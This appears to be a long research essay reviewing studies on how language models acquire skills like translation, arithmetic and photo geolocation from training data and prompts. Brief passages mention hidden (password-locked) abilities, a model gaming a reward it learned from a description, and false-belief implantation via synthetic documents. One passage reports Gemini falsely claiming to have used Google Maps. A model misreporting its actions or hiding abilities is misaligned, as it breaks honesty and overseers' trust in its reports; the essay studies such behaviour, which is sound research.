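None of these studies measures how often a model used a skill as a subtask during training. McCoy and colleagues come closest with the formula (9/5)x + 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. Text written for readers in several countries often gives a temperature in both units, and a model that can convert will predict the second number better. The prompt in the experiment told GPT-4 to multiply by 9/5 and add 32. If GPT-4 learned the conversion from pairs of temperatures, then describing the calculation was enough to elicit a skill learned as a subtask, as the subtask account predicts. But the web also contains many lessons that state the formula and work through examples, and nobody separated the two sources. The converted number also appears in the text, so the example doesn't cover skills whose results people seldom write down.

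Results on sorting numbers are mild evidence that skill does not rise with exposure. McCoy and colleagues counted the phrases "ascending order" and "descending order", and noted that texts probably use ascending order without naming it more often than descending order. Page numbers, dates and numbered lists all go up. If this unnamed use had much effect, GPT-4 should have been noticeably better at ascending order, but the difference was only two percentage points. The evidence is weak because continuing a numbered list requires much less than sorting a jumbled one, and a model that can sort one way may be able to reverse the result easily.

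Even a perfect count of subtask use would leave the cause uncertain, because people write more about easy things, and a model may do well on them because they are easy. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) points out that rare words also tend to be longer and more often begin with a capital letter, either of which could affect a model by itself. Its experiment, in which models copy meaningless sequences, therefore uses only lower-case words and matches their lengths. *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning, One Token at a Time* (2025) makes some test questions harder by using less common items and others by posing the task in a less common form, but it pools them, so either change could be responsible for a lower score on the pooled set. Researchers also can't count anything in the training data of closed models such as GPT-4, so they have to assume that public collections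 like C4 contain tasks in similar proportions.

For photo location, a researcher could estimate subtask use by training two small models to predict captions, one from the pictures alone and one from the pictures and their coordinates. The average number of bits per caption saved by adding the coordinates would measure how much location helps beyond what the first model already infers from the picture. Repeating this for different regions would give a measure of exposure that doesn't depend on whether captions name the place.

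Models might prove better at locating photographs from regions where the coordinates had saved more bits in total. The subtask account predicts this, but so does the explanation that models memorised places, because a region with many informative captions also has many photographs to memorise. Testing on unfamiliar spots within each region would help separate these explanations, but showing whether the captions caused the skill would require training otherwise identical models with and without them.

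## Experiments that remove or ration the examples

Nobody seems to have trained matching models on data with and without captions that depend on place. Researchers have run this kind of experiment on translation, arithmetic and medical knowledge, where the relevant text is easier to find and remove. Translation is the best-documented case. PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter language model that Google described in 2022, translated surprisingly well, although its developers had not deliberately included translations in its training data.

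### Translations in PaLM's training text

In *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023) looked for translations that had got into PaLM's training data by accident. The data contained 780 billion tokens (words and word fragments), half of them from social media conversations and most of the rest from web pages and books. The researchers divided the text into passages of up to 2,048 tokens, each from a single document, and used a program to label the language of every token. They searched for passages that combined English with any of 44 other languages. For most of these languages, a passage counted as bilingual if it contained at least ten consecutive tokens of English and five of the other language.

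They found that 1.4% of passages were bilingual, and read 100 of the English-French ones. Twenty contained translations, and another 20 contained looser equivalents, such as a French quotation that the surrounding English paraphrases. In 55, the English and French texts weren't translations of each other. Some of these were conversations in which people switched languages, and others were bibliographies with French titles or web pages with unrelated text in both languages. The remaining five were errors by the program.

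Briakou and colleagues searched for translations automatically, using a model that converts each sentence into a list of numbers and gives similar lists to sentences that mean the same thing in different languages. They paired each sentence in a passage's less common language with its closest match in the other, and kept the pair if the match was close enough. They found at least one such pair in 0.34% of passages. They report more than 30 million pairs, although their counts by language add up to about 28 million. French had 6.6 million and Gujarati had 5,333. A conventional translation system trained on 3.3 million of the French pairs did nearly as well as one trained on a random sample of the same size from a standard collection, so most of the pairs were probably real translations.

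PaLM's training data therefore included demonstrations of translation in every language checked. But languages with more text also had more passages with translations (the correlation was 0.94). If PaLM translates French better than Gujarati, that could be because it was trained on more French or because it was trained on more translations from French. We can't tell which from the counts.

### Training without the translations

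The researchers then trained smaller versions of PaLM, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, on samples of the same data. In the full sample, passages with translation pairs made up 0.5% of the text. For a second set of models, they replaced those passages with other bilingual text, and for a third set they replaced all the bilingual text with passages in a single language. They kept the total amount of text the same.

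They measured translation into English with BLEU, which compares a model's translation with one by a person:

BLEU = 100 × B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4).

Here pₙ is the share of n-word sequences in the model's translation that also occur in the reference, and B is a penalty for translations that are too short. Suppose a ten-word translation matches the reference except for its fifth word. Then 9 of 10 single words match, 7 of 9 pairs, 5 of 8 triples and 3 of 7 four-word sequences, and the score is about 66. The one wrong word lowers the score by about 34 points because it breaks several overlapping sequences. *Rethinking Multilingual Continual Pretraining* (2025) points out that this also makes BLEU sensitive to stray words in the wrong language.

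These are the average scores for French, German, Spanish and Italian, the four languages with the most text:

| Training text | 1B, zero-shot | 1B, five examples | 8B, zero-shot | 8B, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full sample | 12.5 | 14.8 | 24.0 | 30.4 |
| Without detected translations | 5.1 | 8.9 | 22.2 | 27.4 |
| Without any detected bilingual text | 3.9 | 6.1 | 22.4 | 25.9 |

Without the detected translations, the smaller model's zero-shot score fell by 7.4 points, or 59%, though the change affected only 0.5% of its training text. The larger model's score fell by 1.8 points, or 7.5%.

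The loss may be smaller partly because larger models can learn to translate from weaker evidence. The researchers also trained an 8-billion-parameter model only on text that their filters had classed as English, and it still scored 17.3 zero-shot on these four languages. It could translate only from languages written in the Latin alphabet, many of which share words with English. If larger models do learn from weaker evidence, models need demonstrations less as they grow, which would favour the subtask account.

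The other possible reason is that larger models learn more from the translations the filters missed. The search looked only for whole sentences, so it would have missed a French phrase with its meaning in brackets. Briakou and colleagues say they aimed to remove most of each kind of content, not all of it. The remaining translations may matter even if there are few of them. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, recall that GPT-2 could be prompted to produce some basic French, though its training documents were in English with only occasional scraps of French. One could test the two explanations by training models of several sizes on text with a known number of planted translations.

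### Translations or mixed languages

A newer experiment separates demonstrations from other bilingual text more clearly. In *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained 1.35-billion-parameter models from scratch on English plus French, German or Spanish. They removed all the bilingual documents they could detect, about 2% of the total, and then restored one kind at a time.

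With five examples in the prompt, the average BLEU score was 22.3 for models trained on everything and 9.8 for those trained without bilingual documents. Restoring only the documents that contained translations brought it back to 20.2. Restoring only the mixed-language documents brought it to 12.4. (The scores listed for the separate translation directions give slightly higher averages for the last three, but the pattern is the same.)

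Mixed-language documents contain text in two languages that is related in meaning but not translated, such as an English article with French quotations. Understanding the French may help a model predict the English that follows, so these documents are the closest the experiment comes to using translation as a subtask. They were five times as common as the documents with translations, but restoring them recovered only about a fifth of the lost points, while restoring the translations recovered more than four fifths. This is some evidence against the subtask account, because it suggests that a small model learns to translate mainly from seeing translations. However, we don't know how often translating would have helped the model predict the mixed-language text.

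The models trained without bilingual documents had still learned, evidently from separate texts in the two languages, when two sentences meant roughly the same thing. When Shao and colleagues compared the models' internal activity in a middle layer, they could match a sentence with its translation 92.5% of the time, compared with 93.7% for models trained on everything. The models trained without bilingual documents also did about as well as those trained on everything on one test that asked questions in one language about a passage in another, and only somewhat worse on a second test.

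They were much worse at using this to translate. Asked to translate into German, the model trained without bilingual documents wrote German only 43.6% of the time, compared with 86.6% for the model trained on everything. When it did write German, it often got the gist but lost details, dropping the word "immediately" from one sentence and turning a man's "kids" into his "family" in another. Matching single words between languages was also less accurate, at 55.1% compared with 68.7% in the same layer, so the model had lost part of the skill as well as some of its ability to respond to the request. Even so, these results support the earlier worry that a model may use information it can't report well.

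### One word in the prompt

Briakou and colleagues also tested how the wording of the prompt affected the full-sized PaLM. A translation prompt usually puts "English:" before the sentence and "French:" after it. In the training data, some translations followed labels like these, and others followed the language's own name for itself, such as "Français:". The researchers tried the native names for all 44 languages.

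For translation out of English they used chrF, a score that compares sequences of characters instead of words, again on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Prompt | Average chrF | Output in the right language |
|---|---|---|
| English names, zero-shot | 31.1 | 69.1% |
| Native names, zero-shot | 45.0 | 97.2% |
| English names, five examples | 50.3 | 99.9% |
| Native names, five examples | 50.3 | 99.9% |

Changing the names raised the average by about 14 points, mostly by getting PaLM to write in the right language. With five examples in the prompt, the target language was already clear and the choice of names made no difference. Native names also didn't help with translation into English, where PaLM almost always wrote English anyway.

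So the usual zero-shot test had greatly underestimated what PaLM could do. Xie and colleagues suggest that a model uses the prompt to infer what kind of document it is in, which would explain why the native name helps. "French:" could introduce an English comment about French, whereas "Français:" is more likely to introduce French text. Worked examples still added about five points to the score with native names, so PaLM had gained something from them beyond knowing which language to write.

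The search of the training data found no native-form labels for Arabic, yet using one in the prompt raised the Arabic score from 20.0 to 50.9. A prompt can therefore work well even if its exact format is rare or absent in the training data. For Indonesian, however, using the native-form label more than halved the score, because PaLM wrote Indonesian only about a quarter of the time.

A better prompt helps when the model has misunderstood the task, and there is much less reason to expect it to help otherwise. PaLM often misunderstood which language it should write. o3 already understood that Goedecke wanted a location, which would explain why he found that a long prompt did nothing for it.

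### Damaging access but not the skill

Learning from examples in a prompt also depends on the training data. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning* that models acquire this ability from "parallel structures", pairs of phrases that follow a similar pattern in the same stretch of text. For example, a medical report might mention "mortality rates again in 2015" and later "infant mortality in 2013". A model can predict the second phrase more easily if it uses the pattern in the first.

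To find such pairs, the researchers gave a small GPT-2 model one step of training on earlier phrases and checked whether this made a later phrase easier to predict. They then replaced the last token of the later phrase with a random one and continued training four sizes of GPT-2 on the damaged text. For comparison, they trained other copies on text with the same amount of random damage.

They tested the models on nine simple tasks, such as changing a verb's tense, with 64 to 128 worked examples in each prompt. Damaging the parallel structures reduced accuracy above chance by 51% on average, while random damage reduced it by about 2%. The loss was about 70% for the smallest model and 38% for the largest. But after the researchers fine-tuned the models on 128 examples of each task, accuracy differed by no more than half a percentage point between the two kinds of damage. Damaging the parallel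 structures had evidently made the models worse at learning a task from a prompt, but not at the task itself.

This is fairly direct evidence that a model can learn a skill from one feature of its training data and a way to access it from another. Premise 3, that a written guide connects a skill to a description of the task, relies on a similar separation. But the tasks were so simple that fine-tuning may have taught some of them from scratch. Random words also discourage a model from following patterns, which is harsher than leaving the patterns out. And the experiment used prompts full of examples, not the plain requests that the subtask account is about.

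### Learning about zero

If removing examples prevents a model from learning something, researchers can also test how many it needs. Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026) studied this with the number zero in *Nothing from Something*. They pretrained a model the size of a small GPT-2 on web text with arithmetic symbols and nearly all digits filtered out. The text could still contain words like "nothing", so the model may have been exposed to the idea of zero but not to its use in sums.

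They then trained the model on 10,000 sums such as 4 + 9 − 8 + 8 = 13. Zero was never one of the numbers added or subtracted, or the whole answer, but the digit could appear at the end of an answer such as 10. The model learned these sums but couldn't solve new ones involving zero. A model without language pretraining also failed, as did two open models with about a billion parameters. For the two open models, the researchers replaced the digits with unfamiliar symbols so that the models couldn't rely on sums they had already seen.

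Including a few examples involving zero greatly improved accuracy. With 64 among the 10,000 training sums, the pretrained model got more than 60% of the test sums right, and with 1,024 it got more than 90%. These examples were in the training data, not in a prompt, and at the stated number of training steps the model would have seen each about 160 times. Models without language pretraining needed roughly twice as many to do equally well. Pretraining on ordinary text therefore reduced the number of examples needed to learn the skill, though it had not taught the skill itself.

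The researchers repeated the test for the other digits, leaving out one at a time. The models did best without a digit from the middle of the range, and worst without zero or nine. When the researchers changed the arithmetic to base 8, the models did worst without zero or seven. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the models can fill a gap between familiar numbers but struggle to go beyond them. They describe zero as a special case, but it seems less so given that the models also had difficulty without nine.

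If photo location works similarly, a model might do well on a French district missing from its training captions, because the captions covered the surrounding districts. It might do badly on an isolated island that was also missing. Success in the French district would not show that the model could locate photos without any examples, so researchers testing unfamiliar places should record how similar each one is to places in the captions.

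### Removing a whole subject

Larger experiments have removed all the text on a subject. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters after filtering out documents about a hazardous area of biology. The models lacked much of the relevant knowledge, but their general abilities were unaffected. They also strongly resisted relearning it, even when trained on up to 300 million tokens about the subject. Greenblatt and Roger's password-locked models, by contrast, often recovered a hidden ability after training on a few good demonstrations. So a missing ability and a hidden one can look alike under a plain prompt but respond very differently to training.

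The filtered models could still use information on the subject when the prompt supplied it. They had learned from other text how to read and apply such information, and they mainly lacked the facts.

Rathi and Radford filtered medical text from training data and found that the effect grew with model size, unlike the effect of removing translations. When they removed medical words and phrases, their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. It scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions but no worse than without filtering on other subjects. Removing whole medical documents had a much smaller effect, equivalent to training with about 1/30 of the computing power. This is probably because many documents on other subjects contain some medical text, which makes it more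 plausible that PaLM's smaller relatives learned from translations that the filters had missed.

The two trends are not directly comparable, because BLEU points and computing power are different measures. There is also reason to expect different results, because a model can guess that French *nation* means "nation" but can't work out a drug's side effects from text that never mentions them. Knowing what the roofs in Whitby look like is more like knowing the side effects. The translation results alone therefore don't show that large models would locate photographs well without captions that reveal the place.

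### How much reinforcement learning needs to start from

The effect of later training on a task may also depend on the pretraining data. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, tested this with artificial word problems and models of 100 million parameters. The same calculation could appear in different settings, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. The pretraining data included problems of every length, from 2 to 20 operations, in one setting, but only the shortest problems in another. The researchers varied how common the problems in this second setting were.

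All the models then received the same reinforcement learning, with half the problems from each setting. When the less familiar setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, the models failed to carry their skill over to it. When it made up 1%, they could solve even its 20-operation problems, although they had seen only two-operation problems in that setting during pretraining. A problem counted as solved if at least one of 128 attempts had the right answer and the right steps.

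The 1% came to about 100 million tokens in this experiment and is not a general minimum. The researchers varied the percentage without varying the total, so we can't tell whether the share or the amount mattered. The threshold could lie anywhere between 0.1% and 1%. A model that already knew more about the world might need much less, since language pretraining halved the number of examples a model needed to learn about zero.

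In another part of the study, reinforcement learning made the models more likely to solve familiar kinds of problem on the first attempt, but it didn't increase the share they could solve at least once in 128 attempts. It had made an existing skill more reliable. On somewhat harder problems, it could also extend what the models were able to solve. The result on familiar problems fits faul_sname's suggestion that rewards made a habit of something o3 had learned from captions. So even proof that OpenAI trained o3 specifically for the task wouldn't show where the skill came from, because that training may have worked only because the model had already learned something about places.

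## What a written guide in the training data adds

GeoGuessr players publish guides that teach beginners things like how to tell Swedish road markings from Norwegian ones. According to premise 3, a guide like this in the training data links the skill of locating photographs to a description of the task. Mis-Understandings thought even one blog might be enough.

Two readings of this premise matter most here. On the method reading, the guide teaches the model how to do the task, including facts such as which countries have yellow number plates. On the naming reading, the guide only supplies the words a prompt can use to ask for a skill the model learned from captions.

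If the method reading is right, models should be most accurate on the places that guides cover in the most detail, and should rely on the clues that guides list. If the naming reading is right, a guide to one country should be enough for all of them, because the guide only has to show the model what the question asks for. Accuracy should then depend on how many photographs of a place the model has trained on, not on how much players have written about it. Nobody seems to have tested this by removing the guides from a large model's training data, so the evidence is less direct.

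### Explanations, examples and facts

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tried to identify which training documents had shaped a model's answers. The obvious way is to remove a document, retrain the model and see whether the answer changes, but this is far too expensive to do for millions of documents. They estimated the effect instead:

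influence of document d = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(d, θ).

In this formula, θ is the model's weights, f is the log-probability of the answer, and L is the loss on the document. ∇ is how fast f and L change as the weights change, and H describes how the total training loss curves around the current weights. A document scores highly if adjusting the weights to predict it better would also make the answer more likely. As a check, the researchers removed high-scoring documents from a smaller fine-tuning set and retrained a model. Its accuracy fell significantly more than when they removed the same number of documents at random.

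Researchers scored 5 million passages from the pretraining data of two models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions, and the researchers searched the 500 highest-scoring passages for each question. They found the answers to 55% of the factual questions for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one. For the mathematical questions, they found 7.4% of the answers for the smaller model and none for the larger one. Answers to individual steps appeared in lower-scoring passages for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, so the low rates weren't simply due to the numbers being missing from the data.

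The high-scoring passages for questions about the slope of a line included code and textbook exercises that use the formula (y₂ − y₁)/(x₂ − x₁). Passages showing how to calculate a slope were in the top 100 for 16 of the smaller model's 20 slope questions and for all 20 of the larger model's. A passage that scored highly for one slope question tended to score highly for others, which suggests that the models had learned a procedure that works for any numbers.

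This supports the method reading for mathematics, although Ruis and colleagues count both explanations and worked examples as procedural, so we can't tell what explanations contribute alone. They also scored only a sample of the pretraining data and none of the data from later training. Locating a photo is more like their factual questions, because someone who sees a bollard has to know which countries use that type, while the formula for a slope is the same everywhere. Individual passages usually influenced the factual answers more than the mathematical ones, so if a single blog post does make a difference, it is probably by stating a rare fact and not by explaining how to do the task.

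A grammar book contains both explanations and examples, so researchers can test them separately. Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) did this in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* with Kalamang, a newly documented language that the models had not encountered in training. They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash different parts of a Kalamang grammar in the prompt and scored its translations with a version of chrF that also considers word order. Translations into Kalamang scored 11.0 with no help, 22.6 with only the explanations, 33.7 with only the example sentences and their word-by-word grammatical notes, and 34.4 with the whole book. The explanations make up about four fifths of the text, but adding them to the examples raised the score by only 0.7. For translation into English, the examples alone did slightly better than the whole book.

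The grammar describes the language for linguists rather than teaching it, and a model might use explanations differently if it had trained on them. Still, the result suggests that the examples in a guide may be more useful than the advice. A GeoGuessr guide with pictures of named places would also count as ordinary exposure, just as captioned holiday photographs would.

### A GeoGuessr guide as an extra input

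Luo, Biamby and colleagues (2022), in *G3*, tested a popular online GeoGuessr guide. They used 3,832 sentences from the guide that mention a place in a system that predicts which of 90 countries a Street View picture shows. The system gets information about the picture from ISN, an image network trained on Flickr photographs, and in some versions also from CLIP. It weights each sentence by its estimated relevance to the picture, then uses the weighted sentences, converted to numbers, to help predict the country.

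The researchers also tried replacing the guide with sentences from news stories. In one version with the guide, they trained the system with relevance labels that marked which sentences mentioned the picture's country.

| Text supplied | Right country, ISN | Right country, ISN and CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.3% | 64.5% |
| News sentences | 65.6% | 60.4% |
| Guide | 67.3% | 63.6% |
| Guide with relevance labels | 69.7% | 70.3% |

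The best version with the guide was therefore five percentage points more accurate than the best version without it. Without the labels, the guide raised accuracy by two points for ISN, somewhat more than the variation between training runs. It did not help when the system also had CLIP, where the difference was well within that variation. Luo and colleagues suggest that the guide may be redundant when CLIP is available, which would make sense if CLIP had already learned much of the guide's content from captions.

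It isn't clear that the larger gain in the last row came from the guide's advice either. The labels train the system to connect each picture with sentences that name the right country, which is extra practice at the task. The news sentences had no such labels, so sentences that merely named countries might have worked as well if labeled the same way. The experiment also supplied the guide as an input with every picture, so it shows what a guide can add to a system trained on over 300,000 Street View pictures, but not what a model would remember from training on the guide.

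### Comparing the reasons of models and experts

If models had learned to locate photographs from guides, their reasons should resemble those of expert players. Talreja and colleagues compared the two in 2026. Their team included three champion-level GeoGuessr players, one of whom, Radu Casapu, won the 2025 World Cup. The players wrote 800 chains of reasons for 500 Street View scenes. All three wrote about the same 150 scenes, and they divided the other 350 among themselves. A typical chain starts with clues to the broad region and then narrows the location. One expert cites short bollards with a black cap, which are found in Austria and the former Yugoslavia. The players mentioned roadside infrastructure most often, followed by vegetation and architecture.

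To score a model's chain, a separate language model compares each of its points with the whole of the expert's chain and gives it a mark from 0 to 100. The average mark is the precision, P. Marking the expert's points against the model's chain in the same way gives the recall, R. The two are combined as

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

If a model's precision is 50 and its recall is 40, its F1 is about 44. Listing only a few of the good clues gives high precision but low recall.

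The researchers included some deliberately bad chains for comparison. In one set, a language model that knew the city and country but couldn't see the picture invented plausible reasons. In another, they used an expert's chain for a different place.

| Source of the reasons | Right country | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Expert players | 90.0% to 97.3% | 56.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 77.8% | 43.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.2% | 43.4 |
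| GPT-5 | 88.4% | 42.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.4% | 40.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 69.4% | 29.1 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 58.4% | 24.0 |
| Invented from the known location | – | 18.1 |
| Written for a different place | – | 1.9 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro named the right country slightly more often than the weakest of the three experts, though the experts' percentages seem to cover only the 150 shared scenes. Its reasons matched the experts' much less well than the experts' reasons matched each other's. But even the experts scored only 56.7 when compared with each other, since different clues can identify the same place. On a scale from the invented reasons' score to the experts' score, Gemini 2.5 Pro is about two thirds of the way up.

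The language model's marks are only a rough substitute for an expert's. They differed from the experts' marks by about 12 points on average, with a correlation of 0.69. Random errors should mostly cancel out over hundreds of chains, but any consistent bias against the way models write would remain.

The lower rows are more surprising. Llama 3.2 gave reasons that were only a little better than invented ones, yet it named the right country in 58.4% of scenes. That is far more often than guessing would achieve, so it must have used a lot of information from the pictures that is missing from its reasons. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave reasons of nearly equal quality, but their accuracy differed by over 13 percentage points. This is some evidence that models learned much of the skill from images and not from the kind of clue that guides list.

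As with o3's written reasoning, though, the reason a model gives may not be the one that led to its answer. Talreja and colleagues noticed that in low-scoring chains the models tended to state their conclusion first and then justify it. In one case Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed to have confirmed a location with a Google Maps search, although it had no access to tools. Such a model could use a guide's clue without mentioning it, or mention the clue without using it. A low F1 might therefore show only that models are bad at explaining their answers.

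Some of the gap may also be due to models missing fine detail in images. The experts often relied on small details, such as the yellow and black stripes on the end of a bridge in Panama. The researchers suspect that such details may be lost when a system reduces the picture's resolution. A model that had learned this clue from a guide still couldn't use it if it couldn't detect the stripes.

Models can produce the kind of fact that guides contain. When Gemini 2.5 Pro placed a Czech road in Germany, its explanation was that the reflector on a roadside post was the standard German design. To test whether the post caused the mistake, one could erase it from the picture and ask again. Repeating this for many clues, some in the guides and some not, would show how much a model's accuracy depends on what the guides contain.

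### Learning a behaviour from its description

Experiments on text models have tested more directly what a model can learn from a description. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on descriptions of seven invented chatbots. One of them, Pangolin, was described as answering in German, but the training data contained no examples of this. The researchers then gave GPT-3 an ordinary English question and asked it to reply as Pangolin.

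After training on 300 identical copies of each description, GPT-3 behaved as described at most 6% of the time, compared with 2% before training. The researchers attributed the difference to noise. With 300 different rewordings of each description, it succeeded 17% of the time. Adding examples of other chatbots doing other tasks made no difference if the descriptions weren't reworded. The models were also better at recalling what a chatbot was supposed to do than at doing it.

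GPT-3 could already write German, so the description only had to connect a name with that skill. On the naming reading, a guide does the same for photo location, and this experiment shows that such a connection is possible but unreliable. However, a model can't connect "Pangolin" with German unless it has learned the description, whereas "Where was this photo taken?" is ordinary English, which a model should need much less help from a guide to understand.

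Berglund and colleagues also found that a description can affect later training. They fine-tuned a smaller model, LLaMA-7B, on the descriptions and then prompted it to write film reviews as Pangolin. Reinforcement learning rewarded positive reviews, but gave a much larger reward for writing in German, which the prompt didn't mention. Models trained on the description of Pangolin soon began earning the larger reward, and after 500 steps they replied in German 88% of the time. Models that hadn't been trained on the description never earned the larger reward. If faul_sname is right about o3, a guide might similarly have led it to make its first location guesses, which rewards then reinforced.

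The method reading requires more, because the description has to teach the model something it can't already do. In *Programming by Backprop*, Cook, Sapora and colleagues (2025) tested this with short, randomly generated programs that no model could have seen before. They trained the language model Qwen3-14B on the code of 100 programs, without any examples of their results. When they then asked the model what these programs would produce for particular numbers, it did very badly.

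The model did much better, answering 37% of questions correctly, if it had first trained on the code of 100 other programs and 30 worked examples of each. Training on a new program's code was then about as useful as training on up to 100 examples of what that program does. A model can predict the text of an instruction without being able to follow it, so it has to learn elsewhere how instructions relate to actions. Ordinary training data offer plenty of practice, such as textbooks that explain a method and then work through problems.

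The model could also do the two steps in the opposite order, first training on all the code and then practising on only some of the programs. This order is closer to how developers train chat models, which train on written guides in pretraining and practise following instructions later. Reinforcement learning worked better than fine-tuning for the practice step.

These results make the remark about one blog more plausible. The model trained on each program's code only five times, although the researchers had to vary the wording that introduced it. But it was less reliable than a model with the code in its prompt, and it learned less well from descriptions in ordinary language than from code. A GeoGuessr guide is in ordinary language, and a model would also have to recognise in a picture what the guide describes.

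In another test, Cook and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on ciphers similar to those described earlier. When the examples favoured certain shifts, the model did worse on the others. Training on the cipher's code, which served as a written guide, made its accuracy more even, and combining the code with the examples worked best. If this also applies to photographs, guides may be most useful for countries that few people photograph.

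### Whether one guide is enough

Researchers who deliberately teach models new facts use far more than one document. In *Believe It or Not* and two later studies, a language model wrote many documents that treat a fact as true, and the researchers fine-tuned a model on them. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) used 10,000 documents per false fact in its standard version of this method, but only 200 to 500 in a version that also stated the fact in the prompt. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used the method to instil a behaviour, with 3,000 document ideas for each key fact and one to ten documents for each idea.

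These numbers aren't minimums, and a false fact may need more documents because it conflicts with what the model already learned. *Believe It or Not* (2025) found that making the documents agree with each other and state the fact directly mattered much more than making them look realistic.

One blog post is therefore unlikely to have taught a model to locate photographs, unless the model had already learned most of what it needed. But GeoGuessr players share the same advice in forums and guides, each in their own words, so a model's web training data may include hundreds of versions of the better-known clues. Rewording made the difference between failure and success in Berglund and colleagues' experiments.

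A model might not need a guide to connect the skill with a question. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the distances and directions between known cities and five hidden ones, which had labels such as "City 50337". Each known city was at least 2,000 km from the hidden city it was paired with. The model trained on about 5,000 examples for each hidden city, none of which gave the city's name or asked for it. When the researchers asked which city a label stood for, the model answered correctly 56% of the time on average.

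GPT-3.5 had thus worked out a place because doing so helped it predict something else, and it could then name the place when asked. This is very close to the subtask account of captions, and no guide was involved. The labels may have helped by linking the question to the training examples, and a photograph's location has no such label. But in another task, GPT-3.5 could sometimes describe two mathematical functions it had learned from examples without any label.

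The method was unreliable, especially when smaller models had to learn complicated patterns. GPT-3.5 had also already been post-trained as a chat model, and that post-training may have had the effect that premise 3 attributes to the guide. The same could be true of o3, so it could have learned to report locations without training on a GeoGuessr guide.

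## Whether a prompt can reach a skill the model has learned

According to premise 4, once a model has learned a skill, a prompt that describes the task can get the model to use it. The theory that a model infers its task from the prompt guarantees this only for tasks that people already pose in the training data. The best evidence against premise 4 comes from experiments in which a model failed at a task when simply asked to do it, even though researchers could show that it had much of what the task required.

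### An image generator that failed the ordinary prompt

In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) trained small diffusion models, which generate a picture by starting from random noise and gradually removing it. Each picture was 32 pixels square and showed a circle that was red or blue and large or small. The prompts were lists of numbers that specified the colour and size. The researchers trained the models on 2,048 pictures each of large red, large blue and small red circles, then asked for small blue circles, which were not in the training data. They checked the results with classifiers trained to recognise colour and size.

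Early in training, the models answered this request with something close to one of the familiar combinations. They later began to treat colour and size as separate properties. To find out when, the researchers saved copies of a model during training and asked each copy for a small blue circle in three ways:

- They used the ordinary prompt.
- They altered the model's internal activity by adding or subtracting patterns that correspond to particular properties, such as blueness.
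- They exaggerated the colour in the prompt, specifying a stronger blue than the one they wanted.

Across five training runs, altering the internal activity and exaggerating the colour both worked consistently from about 6,000 training steps. The ordinary prompt worked from about 8,000 steps in some runs and failed throughout in others. So for at least 2,000 steps, the models could draw a small blue circle but didn't when asked in the ordinary way.

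Pushing the activity towards blue didn't work before about step 6,000, so something in the model must have changed by then, and the push can't work only because it gives the model part of the answer. The researchers also put a finished model's prompt-processing component into the earlier copies. With this component, the ordinary prompt began to work at about the same stage as the other two methods. The earlier copies could evidently draw the circle, but their own prompt-processing component did not yet put the rest of the model into the right state.

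Park and colleagues hypothesise that generative models in general learn hidden capabilities suddenly and consistently, but that ordinary prompts may not elicit them. They suggest that the delay before a prompt works can be arbitrarily long. They found some support for this by training on celebrity photographs. After 2 million training steps, a model trained without pictures of women in hats still didn't produce one when prompted, but it did when they altered its internal activity. When they repeated the test with smiling instead of hats, the model eventually learned to produce the missing combination from a prompt.

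Another of their experiments trained models on incomplete descriptions. The researchers removed the colour from half of the training prompts for red triangles, then asked for a blue triangle, which the models had never trained on. The exaggerated prompt always worked after about 1,000 steps, but the ordinary one still failed in three of five runs after 2,000. When the researchers removed the colour from all the red-triangle prompts, the model drew red triangles even when asked for blue ones. Captions also leave out a lot. If Norwegians rarely mention Norway when they caption pictures for each other, a model might connect Norwegian scenery with the other words in those captions and only weakly with the country's name.

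Park and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence comes mainly from artificial data, and that real concepts often form hierarchies or depend on relations between things. Their models also turn descriptions into pictures, whereas photo location starts with a picture and produces a description. The exaggerated prompt was still a prompt, so someone who knew what to ask for could have got the blue circle at 6,000 steps. The experiment therefore shows that a plain request may not be enough, not that every prompt would fail.

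A prompt can also reach a skill before changes to the model's internal activity can. In *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?*, She, Li and colleagues (2025) studied saved copies of the language model CrystalCoder, after briefly fine-tuning each copy on conversations. When prompted, the model could express anger earlier in training than the researchers could make its replies angrier by altering its internal activity, which had no notable effect until about 68% of the way through. So when this kind of intervention fails, the model may still have the skill.

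### Biographies a model could recite but not use

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, studied whether a model can answer questions about facts it has memorised. They invented 100,000 people and gave each a short biography, with one sentence each for birth date, birth city, university, subject of study, employer and place of work. They trained small language models from scratch on the biographies, fine-tuned them on questions and answers about half of the people, and tested them on questions about the other half. Fine-tuning could therefore teach a model how to answer questions, but not the answers to the test questions.

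When each person had one biography and the facts always came in the same order, a model could reproduce the text almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. More than half of its correct answers were birth dates, which always came straight after the name. A model more than five times as large also failed, even after 1,350 passes through the biographies. Varying the training text made a huge difference:

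| Biographies in the training text | Test questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
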